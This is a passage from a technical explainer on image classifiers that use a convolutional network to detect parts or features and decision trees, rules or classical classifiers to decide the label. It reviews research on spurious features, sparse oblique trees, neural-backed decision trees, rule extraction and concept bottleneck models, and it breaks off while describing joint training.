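# Image classifiers that detect parts with a convolutional network and decide the object with trees, rules or classical machine learning

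## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a name for the thing in it. For most of the 2010s the standard kind was the convolutional network (CNN), a neural network that slides small learned filters over an image to produce feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording where a pattern occurs. Filters in the first layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine those responses to detect patterns as specific as fur or a wheel. Near its end the network condenses the maps into one list of numbers, often a couple of thousand long. The part that produces this list is called the feature extractor, and the part that turns it into a label is the decision stage. In an ordinary CNN the decision stage is a single linear layer. For each class, it multiplies every number in the list by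 a learned weight and adds up the products, then picks the class with the largest total. Engineers usually train both stages together, "end to end", from pixels to label, without specifying which patterns the network should look for.

Researchers have repeatedly proposed using the CNN only to detect parts and properties, such as a handle or a striped coat, and using another method to decide what the object is. A property of this kind that people have a name for is called a concept. The other method may be a decision tree, which is a classifier that applies a sequence of tests, where each result leads to another test or to a label. It may also be a set of logical rules of the form "if this and this, then that", or a classical classifier that predates deep learning, such as the support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes in a space of measurements. The idea has no single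 founding paper.

Trees and short rule lists are attractive because a person can read them. A support vector machine with a curved boundary is hardly more readable than a neural network, so the case for using one rests instead on the hope that a system that decides by parts will rely less on things that happen to accompany the object in the training photographs.

For example, a CNN might process a photograph of a kitchen object and report three properties: whether it has an open top, whether it has a flat base, and what sort of handle it has, if any. A tree can then sort mugs, bowls and saucepans by checking these properties in turn. If the object lacks an open top or a flat base, as a funnel lacks a flat base, it is none of the three. If it has both, no handle means a bowl, a loop means a mug, and a long bar means a saucepan. The handle question needs three possible answers because mugs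 and saucepans both have handles, open tops and flat bases, so a yes or no would not separate them. Somebody has to choose the list of properties, and the tree cannot separate objects that differ only in properties missing from that list.

Suppose someone trains a CNN end to end on photographs labelled "mug", "bowl" and "saucepan", in which most of the mugs are on desks and most of the saucepans are on stoves. Wood grain and the corner of a keyboard then predict "mug" about as well as the loop handle does, and training favours any pattern that predicts the label. The trained network may miss a mug on a lawn or return "mug" for an empty desk. In the hybrid, the desk supposedly can't affect the decision, because the tree doesn't test for desks.

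### Spurious features in ordinary classifiers

The desk is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but does not belong to the object. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) call a feature "core" if it is always part of the object's definition, and "spurious" if it tends to appear with the object without being part of it, like the fingers in pictures of sticking plasters. They also give the field's standard example, a CNN that associated cows with green pasture and failed to recognize cows on a beach.

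Singla and Feizi's study used models that are now dated, but it counted cases of the problem in ImageNet, the standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They took 232 classes from those on which various models did best and worst. For each class, they picked the five numbers in the network's feature list that contributed most to the class score (average value times weight). The network was a CNN made robust to tiny deliberate distortions, because people find the features of such networks easier to interpret. Five crowd workers then looked at the five images that activated each feature most strongly, with heatmaps over the relevant regions, and judged whether the highlighted area showed the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 features were spurious, about one in seven, and they fell in 93 of the classes. All five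 features were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt". Because the classes came from the two ends of the accuracy range, one in seven is not a rate for ImageNet as a whole.

Singla and Feizi tested whether classifiers depended on these features by adding mild noise to one region of an image at a time. A ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, recognised 95.4% of the test pictures of drakes. Noise on the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Drakes are an extreme case. Across classes, four standard CNNs lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones, although noise on the background should matter much less.

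The noise test does not distinguish features that only help a classifier from those that can fool it on their own. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) focused on the second kind, calling a spurious feature "harmful" if it triggers the class when the object is absent. Images of bird feeders with no bird were classified as "hummingbird", and images of graffiti as "freight car". Images of bees on a feeder were also classified as "hummingbird", although "bee" is itself an ImageNet class.

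They searched all 1,000 classes. For each class, they broke the class score down into separate directions of variation among the training images, generated a picture that maximised each direction starting from plain grey, and had a person check whether the result showed the object or something else. About 13 hours of labelling yielded 322 harmful features in 233 classes. For 100 of these features, they collected 75 real photographs each that contained the feature but not the object. They then measured how well a classifier's score for the class separated those photographs from photographs of the object, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ConvNeXt-L, a strong CNN of the time, averaged 0.803 when trained on ImageNet alone and 0.910 after earlier training on a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Some of the spurious features, including bird feeders, are classes of their own in the larger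 version. Each photograph collected had already misled at least two of four classifiers, so the scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often an everyday photograph will mislead a classifier.

Neuhaus and colleagues also tried setting a harmful feature's contribution to zero wherever it added to a class's score, without changing the rest of the network. With this change, the hardened CNN they had used for the search went from 0.630 to 0.763 on the spurious photographs and lost 0.6 points of ordinary accuracy. So a designer can remove some spurious features from the decision stage without replacing that stage with a tree, once someone has identified them.

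Measurements from November 2026 suggest that better architectures and much larger training sets have not solved these problems. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) erased the object from ImageNet photographs, filled the hole with plausible background and kept the 1,137 scenes that passed human inspection. Six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. When the team pasted other objects into the scenes, all 35 models tested, including CNNs, became less accurate as the pasted object became less similar to the scene's original class. Accuracy was roughly 9 to 19 points lower for the worst-matched pairs than for the best-matched. Pasting leaves artefacts, but the decline remained after controlling for position, size and visible edges. Bersch and colleagues measured similarity from the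 classifiers' own weights, and the decline had a different shape when they used distances from a dictionary of word meanings instead.

Neighbouring objects have a similar effect. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) sorted everyday photographs by whether an object appeared with things it is usually found with (a toaster with a microwave) or with unusual ones (a toaster with a car). Models from several modern families scored 5 to 11 points lower on the unusual combinations. More training data did not narrow the gap in their comparison of CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, with OpenCLIP, trained on about 2 billion. The gap was 9.5 points for CLIP and 11.0 for OpenCLIP.

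The same team generated scenes that pair objects never seen together in the standard photograph collection, and asked people to list what was in them. People found the main object 97.3% of the time, one point less than when it appeared alone, so it was plainly visible. A recent vision model found it 98% of the time when it appeared alone, but only 67% of the time in these scenes. When the researchers trained the same model on images with extra objects pasted in, it found 96%. This training is an alternative remedy that leaves the architecture unchanged, but it helped much less on ordinary photographs, where it narrowed a gap of 5.5 points to about 4.

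The problem is much worse for some classes than others, which averages don't show. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted the same cut-out objects onto eight kinds of background and compared the results with plain grey. Airplanes lost 51 points of accuracy over buildings, while dogs never lost more than about two points on any background. A few classes seem hardly to need their object. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) describes networks whose background regions still signal "basketball" after a mask covers the ball, apparently because of the players and the court. Masking experiments call for some caution, though, because the mask itself can change the prediction. In the same work, a mask over a web with no spider in it was enough to change "spider web" to "garden spider". Chatbots that accept images also recognise objects less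 well without the usual cues and report absent objects when those cues are present, according to *SpurLens* (2025).

### The argument as three premises

The problem is real, then, and current. Whether deciding by parts solves it depends on three premises, all of which have to hold:

1. The CNN detects each part from the part itself.
2. The decision stage sees nothing except the CNN's reports about parts.
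3. The rules say what makes the object what it is.

If any one of them fails, the desk can get back in.

The proposal requires that the decision stage receive only information about which parts are present. This premise looks the easiest to secure, because the designer controls what is passed to that stage. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the best-known modern form of the proposal, the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then predicts the label from those predictions alone. This design satisfies the premise only if the output for "handle" carries no information beyond whether a handle is present.

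It is much less certain that the CNN detects a part from the pixels that show it. The handle detector is also a network trained on photographs. If most of the handles in those photographs are on mugs, and most of the mugs are on desks, then the desk predicts "handle" for the same reason it predicted "mug". Testing the detector on more photographs from the same collection will not reveal this. Koh and colleagues warn in a footnote that a model relying on spurious correlations can still score well on concepts when the test images are skewed.

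A result from Bersch and colleagues suggests that this premise is crucial. They examined where recognition failed inside vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and combine information across them. In some failures, many patches indicated the right object but the final prediction was wrong, and a better decision stage might correct such errors. But most of the accuracy lost on mismatched backgrounds came from images where the patches held little evidence of the object for a tree to use. The test covered whole objects in transformers, and part detectors in CNNs may behave differently, but it suggests that much of the trouble arises in the neural network, which the proposal keeps.

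A person writing the rules can define a mug by its loop handle, open top and flat base, and leave out the saucer. An algorithm that fits a tree to data picks whichever concepts separate the training classes, so it may well use "stands on a saucer" if that is on the list. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this problem too, giving the example of swelling, which may accompany severe arthritis without causing it. A concept bottleneck model can still use that correlation. Hand-written rules, on the other hand, can fail when an object lacks an expected part. The kitchen tree would call a mug with a broken handle a bowl.

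The proposal could also lower accuracy even if it works as intended, because a classifier that ignores an object's surroundings would lose a cue that is right more often than not. When Bersch and colleagues showed models the object alone on a neutral background, accuracy dropped by 12 to 16 points, though part of that drop may be because such pictures look unlike the training data.

### Recognition by parts before deep learning

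Recognition-by-components, a theory in cognitive psychology, holds that people identify an object by dividing it into its main components and working out how they fit together. *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how computer vision had its own versions of this idea well before deep learning. Burl and colleagues, for instance, treated an object as a constellation of parts and scored an image by how strongly the part detectors responded and how plausible the arrangement of parts was. The detectors were templates or hand-designed local measurements. Researchers largely dropped such models once deep networks beat them on accuracy.

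Li, Wang and colleagues then built a very literal modern version of the proposal. A network marks out the parts in the image, and hand-written rules specify which parts must touch. For example, a bird's torso should connect to its head and legs. The system picks the class whose rules fit best, weighting each rule by how often that connection occurs in the training images. They wanted it to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny deliberate changes to an image that mislead a classifier. Under one such attack, on a set of 125 categories, their system kept 33.9% accuracy, while two networks that judge the object as a whole kept 9.3% and 12.0%. Resistance to such attacks does not establish that a classifier ignores the background, such as the desk under the mug.

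A second group of earlier systems used describable attributes instead of physical parts. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 classifiers for traits such as "mustache", "round jaw" and "eyeglasses", and gave their scores to a support vector machine that decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The system scored 83.62% on a standard test. Adding classifiers that judged whether a feature resembled a particular person's, such as a nose like a certain actor's, raised the score to 85.29%, the best result at the time.

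In the same paper, people matched the photographs correctly 99.20% of the time, and 94.27% of the time with the faces blacked out, using hair, clothing and setting. Kumar and colleagues concluded that an algorithm could also score well without using the face, so they masked out everything else rather than relying on the attribute classifiers to ignore it. The final classifier still received information about the photograph as well as the person. The attributes included "flash lighting", "posed photo" and "environment", and adding quality measures based on image and file size helped slightly.

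In the same year, *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used attributes to recognise animals without any training images of them. A person describes the animal (striped, hoofed, and so on), and the system matches the description against attributes it has learned from other animals. An ordinary classifier cannot do this because it has no weights for a class it was never trained on. The dataset had over 30,000 images of 50 animal classes, described by 85 attributes. For years afterwards, attribute-based models were most popular for recognising classes without training images. When every class had plenty of labelled examples, end-to-end networks soon became more accurate than both systems. Koh and colleagues write that this gave researchers the impression that they had to choose between accuracy and named concepts.

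## How can a tree or a set of rules replace the last layers of a network?

The quickest way to build one of these hybrids is to keep a trained CNN and change only what comes after the features. An engineer removes the decision stage, runs every training image through the rest of the network and stores the output numbers in a table, with one row per image, one column per feature and a column for the correct label. Any classifier that works on tables can learn from it. This takes much less work than training a network to detect named parts, because nobody has to mark parts such as handles in thousands of pictures first, but nobody knows what the feature columns mean.

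### Classical classifiers on a network's features

The usual choices for the new decision stage are a support vector machine, a random forest or boosted trees. A linear support vector machine, which some early CNN object detectors used, decides by a weighted sum of the features, much like the network's own linear layer. The two differ mainly in how training chooses the weights. A random forest grows hundreds of decision trees on random samples of the table and combines their votes. Boosted trees grow one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

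These methods are useful when labelled images are scarce, because the CNN can be reused from another task and only the small classifier needs training. For example, researchers have trained random forests on CNN features to classify medical and aerial images. But a vote among hundreds of trees is no easier to follow than the layer it replaced. A readable decision requires a single tree, which *Hybrid AI models* proposes for fields that require transparency.

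A single ordinary tree can lose a lot of accuracy. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) compares a classic decision tree on the features of ResNet18, a mid-sized CNN, with the network's own last layer. On CIFAR10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the tree scored 93.97% and the network 94.97%. On CIFAR100, which has a hundred classes, the tree scored 64.45% and the network 75.92%. The network's features still help the tree a great deal. Decision trees in general trail neural networks by up to 40% on image datasets, according to AIhub's *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020), a plain-language account by the same team.

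A classic decision tree tests one feature at a time, such as whether feature 212 is above 0.4. The CNN learned its features together with a layer that adds them up, so the evidence for "mug" may be spread across dozens of features, none of them decisive alone. A tree that tests single features has to approximate a slanted boundary between classes with many small steps, and each split leaves fewer training images for the next.

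### Trees that weigh several features at once

An oblique tree avoids the staircase. Each of its tests multiplies several features by learned weights, adds the results and sends the image left or right depending on whether the total is above a threshold. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, use a sparse version, in which most of the weights are exactly zero. In a toy problem with two features from their slides, a tree that tests one feature at a time needs 15 leaves (end points that carry a label) and still gets 4% of cases wrong, while their oblique tree gets 2% wrong with five leaves.

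In older CNNs with several layers after the last convolutional one, the tree replaces all of those layers and is trained to copy their answers. For each training image, the convolutional layers produce a feature list z, and the layers being replaced produce an answer y. The tree learns to predict y from z, even when y is wrong. An engineer who wants the most accurate classifier rather than the closest copy can train the tree on the true labels instead. The choice makes little difference when the network already classifies nearly all its training images correctly.

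Training minimises the following quantity:

E = Σₙ L(yₙ, T(zₙ)) + λ Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖₁

The first sum runs over the training images. T(zₙ) is the tree's label for image n, and L is a penalty for disagreeing with yₙ. The second sum runs over the tests in the tree, and ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in test i. λ sets how strongly the weights are penalized. As λ increases, more weights drop to zero and the tree gets smaller, but at some point it also becomes less accurate.

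Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. This fails for a tree with hard left-or-right tests, because a tiny nudge usually sends every image down the same path as before and the error doesn't move. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán use an algorithm called Tree Alternating Optimization instead. It starts from a full tree of fixed depth with random weights and improves one node at a time while holding the others still:

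1. At each leaf, set the label to the commonest class among the images that arrive there.
2. At each test, try both branches for every image that arrives, and record which branch leads to the better answer.
3. Fit a linear classifier, with the sparsity penalty, that sends as many of those images as possible to their better branch.
4. Work upwards from the deepest level to the root, then start again from the bottom, until the total stops falling.

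Each image reaches at most one test on each level of the tree, so a computer can fit the tests on a level in parallel. If the penalty removes every weight from a test, that test sends all images the same way, so the algorithm deletes it. Training therefore also determines the size of the tree, up to the maximum depth that the engineer set.

In the basic version, the test at the root tends to use far more features than tests lower down. The root handles every image, so its total error is large, while the penalty on a weight is the same throughout the tree. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán changed this by multiplying each test's penalty by the number of images that reach it, raised to a power α. With α set to 1, the penalty on a weight is proportional to the number of images. The root used 341 of the 400 available features in one tree with α at −0.25, and 122 in a tree with α at 1.

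The main experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes, and LeNet-5, a very small CNN by current standards. The best tree has 12 leaves and applies at most four tests to each picture. It mislabelled 11.7% of the test pictures. The layers it replaced did about one percentage point better, which puts the original network's error near 10.7%, but they used 59,134 parameters, compared with the tree's 1,298 non-zero weights. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán also fitted ordinary trees, which use one feature per test, to the same features. A standard algorithm produced a tree with 5,567 nodes and 23.4% error, and their own algorithm produced one with 4,400 nodes and 21.8% error. Better optimisation therefore reduced the error by less than two points, while combining features within each test reduced it by about ten more.

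The method also works on VGG16, a much larger CNN, though the task was still modest. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2021) tested it on 16 ImageNet classes such as goldfish, school bus and lion. The network's test error was 6.79%. A tree that used 1,366 of the 8,192 features had an error of 7.90%, and a tree with exactly one leaf per class used only 408 features and had an error of 9.56%.

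A tree can match a network's accuracy but decide for different reasons, so Hada and colleagues checked whether their tree revealed anything about the network. They identified which features send images towards a given leaf, then went back to the original VGG16, with its original last layers, and switched off the features that send images away from that leaf. This typically meant altering 10 to 40 features. They could make the network give every image the same label, or stop it from ever giving a particular one, and most of the time it behaved as the tree predicted. This is better evidence than matching error rates because it directly tests the effect of changing the network.

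Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán examined a picture of an oddly shaped bag that both their network and their tree mistook for a sneaker. The tree's test for separating bags from sneakers uses just 32 features. Each feature in a convolutional layer depends on a known patch of the image, so they could map those patches. Most of the test's weight fell near the top left, where a bag usually has a corner and a shoe has empty space. When they drew in the missing corner, both the network and the tree recognised the bag.

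This test is the closest the sparse oblique tree comes to recognising an object by its parts, but it seems to detect only whether anything is in one area of the frame. That works when every item sits in the same position. The test is also one of the shorter ones, with 32 features. Separating coats from shirts takes 193, and the average over the tree's 11 tests is 118. A person can easily follow the order of the tests, but each test is a weighted sum of about a hundred unnamed features.

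### Trees built from the network's own class weights

The oblique tree can't pass gradients back, so the CNN underneath never adapts to it. Wan and colleagues designed Neural-Backed Decision Trees to avoid this problem. Their tree replaces only the final linear layer, and the network then trains further with the tree in place.

The tree is built from weights the network already has. The final linear layer holds one list of weights per class, and two classes with similar lists depend on similar features. The lists are first scaled to a common size. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly joins the most similar classes or groups until everything belongs to one group. Each group gets the average of its members' lists. The finished tree has the classes as its leaves, and building it requires no images.

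To classify an image, the program multiplies the image's features by the weight list of each branch and converts the totals into probabilities. An ordinary tree would now take the likelier branch and forget the other. Wan and colleagues keep both, and give each class the product of the probabilities along its path:

p(class) = p(first branch) × p(second branch) × … × p(last branch)

Suppose a photograph shows a cat, but the root assigns 0.6 to vehicles and 0.4 to animals. The next test under vehicles assigns 0.5 each to car and truck, while the one under animals assigns 0.9 to cat. Multiplying along each path gives 0.30 each for car and truck and 0.36 for cat, so the tree returns "cat" despite the error at the root. However, the answer is somewhat harder to interpret because it depends on branches that the displayed path leaves out. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán reject soft trees in general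 for this reason, arguing that the tree becomes a black box again if every image travels down every path.

The training loss has two terms:

Loss = β × (error of the ordinary last layer) + ω × (error of the tree)

Both errors are cross-entropies, which grow as the probability of the correct class shrinks. The weight ω starts at zero and rises during training while β falls, because the tree's term slows learning when the class weights are still close to meaningless. On CIFAR100, this extra training raised the accuracy of a tree on ResNet18 features from 61.93%, some 14 points below the original network, to 77.09%, about one point above it.

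The extra training also improves the network when it keeps its ordinary last layer, so the figures from Wan and colleagues suggest a less flattering comparison than the joint gain in accuracy and readability they present. The table gives accuracy in per cent. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and WideResNet and EfficientNet are two stronger CNNs.

| Images | Network | Original | After tree training, ordinary last layer | After tree training, tree |
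|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ResNet18 | 94.97 | – | 94.82 |
| CIFAR100 | ResNet18 | 75.92 | 76.96 | 77.09 |
| CIFAR100 | WideResNet | 82.09 | 82.87 | 82.97 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet18 | 64.13 | 66.55 | 64.23 |
| TinyImageNet | WideResNet | 67.65 | 68.51 | 67.72 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet | 77.23 | – | 76.60 |

When both use the same retrained network, the tree matches an ordinary layer on CIFAR100 and trails it by up to 2.3 points on TinyImageNet, so the gain comes from the training. The tree still stays within a point of the original network on full ImageNet, which is far better than classic trees achieve.

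The tree's tests separate groups of classes, such as animals from vehicles and then mammals from other animals. With the kitchen objects of the previous section, it might first separate crockery from pans and then mugs from bowls, but it would have no test for a handle. The groups get their names afterwards from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns from general to specific. A node above "cat" and "dog" gets the name of the narrowest category that includes both.

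Those names can mislead, because the tree groups classes that the network represents similarly. Wan and colleagues explain that birds are visually closer to planes than to cats because birds and planes both appear in the sky, and that fish and boats may share a node because both are aquatic. They count this as a strength, since a tree built on visual similarity is more accurate than one built on WordNet's categories. But such groups also suggest that a tree may not keep the background out of the decision.

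The groups carry over to new objects to some extent. Wan and colleagues tested the animal-or-vehicle node of a tree trained on CIFAR10 on pictures from 71 classes outside that dataset. The node classified 74.79% of the pictures correctly, compared with 66.08% for the original network, where any animal label counted as correct for an animal.

Wan and colleagues also tested whether people find the tree useful. Each participant saw three classified images and had to pick the one that the model got wrong, using either the tree's sequence of decisions (without the last one) or a saliency map, which is a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most. Participants got 237 of 600 answers right with the tree and 87 with the heatmap. Guessing would give about 200, so the tree helped only a little, and the heatmaps seem to have misled people. In another test, participants classified badly blurred photographs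 after seeing both models' suggestions. They sided with the tree in 52% of answers, although it was right on only 30% of the images. Wan and colleagues call this improved trust, but it could equally be a warning that an orderly list of decisions makes a wrong answer more convincing.

### Rules over filters that are on or off

A person could not describe the tests in either kind of tree as properties of the object. Rule extraction tries to produce tests that a person can describe, by working with whole filters. Earlier research on scene photographs found that filters in the last convolutional layer often respond to recognisable things, like beds or trees. If each filter stands for one such thing, a rule about filters can be read as a rule about the things in the image.

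*ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020), an early system of this kind built at Fujitsu, reduces each filter's output to on or off, grows a decision tree on the results and turns each path through the tree into a rule. In tests on VGG16 networks trained to tell apart three kinds of road scene, the rules were on average about 10 percentage points less accurate than the network at the best settings. The team named the filters by hand, and with those names, one rule classifies a picture with a crowd and no grass as a street.

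*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) refines the same method. It starts with a trained VGG16, whose last convolutional layer has 512 filters, and proceeds in five steps.

The first step measures how strongly each filter responds to each training image. The program squares all the numbers in the filter's feature map, adds them up and takes the square root. The result, called the norm, is large if the filter's pattern is strong or widespread in the image. The norm doesn't record where the pattern was, so no later rule can require a handle to be attached to a cup.

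Next, every filter gets its own threshold:

θ = 0.6 × (mean of the filter's norms) + 0.7 × (their standard deviation)

If a filter's norms have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, its threshold is 0.6 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 8.8. The engineer chooses the two multipliers. ERIC used the mean alone as the threshold.

The third step compares each norm with its threshold and writes 1 or 0 in a table with a row for every image and a column for every filter. Norms of 8.9 and 30 both become 1. From here on, the program works only with this table.

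An algorithm called FOLD-SE-M then learns rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly unless they are penguins". For each class, the algorithm collects conditions that hold for many images of the class and few others. If some images of other classes still satisfy the conditions, it swaps the roles of the two groups and learns a rule for the exceptions, which may have exceptions of their own. To classify a new image, the program uses the first rule in the list that applies.

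At this stage the rules mention filter 54 or filter 3. The fifth step gives the filters names. For each filter that appears in a rule, the program takes the ten images with the largest norms and keeps only the regions where the filter responded. It compares those regions with outlines that people have drawn around the objects, and calculates what share of the region each kind of object fills. The filter gets the name of the highest-scoring object, plus any others that score nearly as high. If cabinets score 0.5 and doors 0.4, the filter may end up as "cabinets1 door1". With names in place, a rule looks like this:

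```
target(X,'bathroom') :- not bed(X), bathtub(X), not ab1(X).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if". Image X shows a bathroom if the bathtub filter is on, the bed filter is off and exception ab1 does not apply. Another rule in the list defines ab1.

This is much easier to read than a sum of a hundred weights, but it doesn't define a bathroom. "No bed" is useful because one of the other classes was "bedroom", just as "no grass" identified a street only because the alternatives were desert roads and forest roads. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge this about their own rules, which no person would rely on outside the choice between those three classes. So the proposal's third premise, that the rules describe what makes the object what it is, fails here even if every filter is named correctly.

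Padalkar and colleagues tested the system on growing sets of indoor scenes, beginning with bathrooms and bedrooms, and on 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The table below gives accuracy, then fidelity, which is the share of images on which the rules give the same answer as the original network, and then the total number of conditions in all the rules, which measures how much a person has to read. In the last column, the CNN was trained further with Elite BackProp, a method that makes each class activate only a few filters strongly.

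| Classes | Original CNN | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 scenes | 97% | 89%, 89%, 52 | 92%, 93%, 28 | 92%, 93%, 12 |
| 3 scenes | 94% | 81%, 82%, 118 | 84%, 85%, 49 | 86%, 87%, 16 |
| 5 scenes | 85% | 63%, 65%, 171 | 64%, 67%, 131 | 67%, 70%, 30 |
| 10 scenes | 70% | 36%, 39%, 208 | 42%, 46%, 131 | 44%, 49%, 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73%, 73%, 626 | 75%, 75%, 418 | 85%, 85%, 99 |

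NeSyFOLD beats ERIC in every row and needs fewer conditions. With two classes, it is 5 points behind the network it replaces, and with ten it is 28 points behind. At ten classes, the rules disagree with the network on more than half of the images, so they are a poor explanation of it.

Padalkar and colleagues partly blame the network, which had learned the ten scenes poorly. For that set, they learned the rules from only the tenth of the training images on which the network was most confident. On the traffic signs, the CNN was right 98% of the time and the plain rules 75%, which suggests that a weak network isn't the main problem. Elite BackProp recovered ten points on average, with large differences between runs. A more general cause, which they also name, is that the third step loses information by reducing each filter to on or off. The loss grows as more classes depend on more filters.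 The similarity of the classes also matters. Two other sets each had three road scenes, but the rules trailed the network by 4 points on the easier set and by 10 on the one that included both driveways and highways.

The names are less certain than the rules. Padalkar and colleagues checked the names by hand, on test images that the rules had classified correctly. They counted a name as correct if any one of the objects in it was visible where the filter responded. Longer, vaguer names passed more often, as one would expect, since "cabinets1 door1" is correct whenever there is a cabinet or a door.

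### Training the features to suit the rules

If forcing continuous numbers into yes or no after training causes the loss of accuracy, one remedy is to train the network to produce values close to yes or no from the start. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* that extracted rules are often less accurate than the original CNN, and they try to fix this with sparse, class-specific filters.

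Vision transformers pose a harder problem, because they have no filters that each respond to one local pattern. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, therefore add a layer for the rules to use. A transformer gathers its information about the whole image in one summary list of numbers. They remove the usual decision stage and connect that summary to 128 new units, each with an output between 0 and 1. Three penalties then shape the units during training:

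- A contrastive loss pulls the outputs for images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart.
- An entropy loss penalises values near 0.5, so that rounding them to 0 or 1 later loses little.
- A sparsity loss keeps most units near zero for any one image, which keeps the rules short.

After training, the program rounds every output, and FOLD-SE-M learns rules from the table as before. On scene photographs and traffic signs, the rules were on average 5.14% more accurate than the standard transformer. This reverses the usual result, in which readable rules lower accuracy. Part of the gain may come from the training, as with Neural-Backed Decision Trees, because the standard transformer was trained without the contrastive loss.

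The 128 units may also detect whole classes instead of parts. None of the three penalties refers to parts, and Padalkar and Gupta write that the training encourages each unit to respond mainly to images of one class. If a unit turns on only for bathrooms, it is a bathroom detector, whatever name it gets afterwards, and the rule "bathroom if this unit is on" leaves the whole decision inside the network. Rules can also consist of absences. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of methods for understanding networks, illustrate the system with a rule that identifies a bathroom by the lack of a refrigerator, a stove and a kitchen island, which a photograph of a beach would also satisfy.

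Naming units after training works best when they have few possible meanings. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) describes a method that learns logical formulas over the outputs of a CNN. It tests the method on noughts-and-crosses boards where handwritten digits stand for X, O and blank. The CNN has three output units for each square. After training, the researchers check which unit activates for which symbol, and can then write the formulas in terms of X, O and blank. The match is easy to verify because there are only three units and three symbols. For a network with 512 filters trained on photographs of rooms, there is no such list of possible meanings to check against.

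### What is readable when the inputs have no names

These designs show how little of a network a decision needs. Hada and colleagues' smallest tree uses 408 of 8,192 features to separate 16 classes, and NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp uses about eight filters to tell bathrooms from bedrooms. An engineer can trace a wrong answer to a particular test and, as with the bag, work out what to change in the picture. On small problems, these designs reduce accuracy by a few points at most.

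How far the rules explain the original network is open to dispute. Sawant and Krejčí warn that extracted rules often summarise where the network's decision boundaries lie, and may not describe the computation that produces them. The fidelity figures support this warning, at least for more than a handful of classes. The warning matters less if the hybrid replaces the network in use, because the rules then make the decision and anyone can check how they led from the features to the label.

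People cannot check the features in the same way as the rules. "Bathtub" in the NeSyFOLD rule means that one filter's norm exceeded its threshold, and the evidence that the filter responds to bathtubs is ten photographs. Townsend and colleagues found one filter whose top images shared only the presence of something in the middle: cars in two images, a lake in another and planks of wood in another. They named it "TreesMisc" and included it in the rules alongside "Grass" and "Crowd". Padalkar and colleagues suggest that people could one day use existing filters to write rules for new classes, for instance that a picture with sand and water shows a beach, but the accuracy of such rules would depend on whether the filters were named correctly.

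Replacing the last layers in this way does little to ensure that the classifier recognizes the mug on the desk by its handle rather than by the desk's wood grain. The decision stage receives whatever features the CNN found useful, which can include a column that responds to wood grain and another that responds to loop handles. Using both can help a tree copy the network's answers, which is what it is trained to do. Someone reading the finished tree wouldn't notice, because the columns are labeled only by number. A test is about handles by design only if somebody decides, before training, which output is supposed to mean "handle".

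## How can named parts be placed between the image and the decision?

An engineer can fix the meanings of a network's features before training, instead of guessing afterwards what each one responds to. The engineer lists the concepts, people label the training photographs with them, and the network learns one output for each. Koh and colleagues showed that this takes only a small change to an ordinary CNN. They resized one layer to have one unit per concept and added a penalty that grows when a unit's output differs from its concept's label, so the labels are needed only during training.

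### The concept bottleneck model

In symbols, the model is:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The CNN g turns the image x into k numbers, one for each concept. The decision stage f turns those numbers into the predicted label ŷ. Koh and colleagues call the k numbers a bottleneck because f receives nothing else.

They compared three ways of training the pair. All three use a loss L_Y that penalises wrong labels and a loss L_C that penalises wrong concepts. For training image i, the correct concepts are cᵢ and the correct label is yᵢ.

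Independent training fits the two functions separately:

f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ), and g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

The decision stage learns from correct concepts and encounters the CNN's mistakes only in use. Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to what g actually outputs, by minimising Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ). If the handle detector is unreliable, f can learn to give it less weight. Joint training fits both functions at once:

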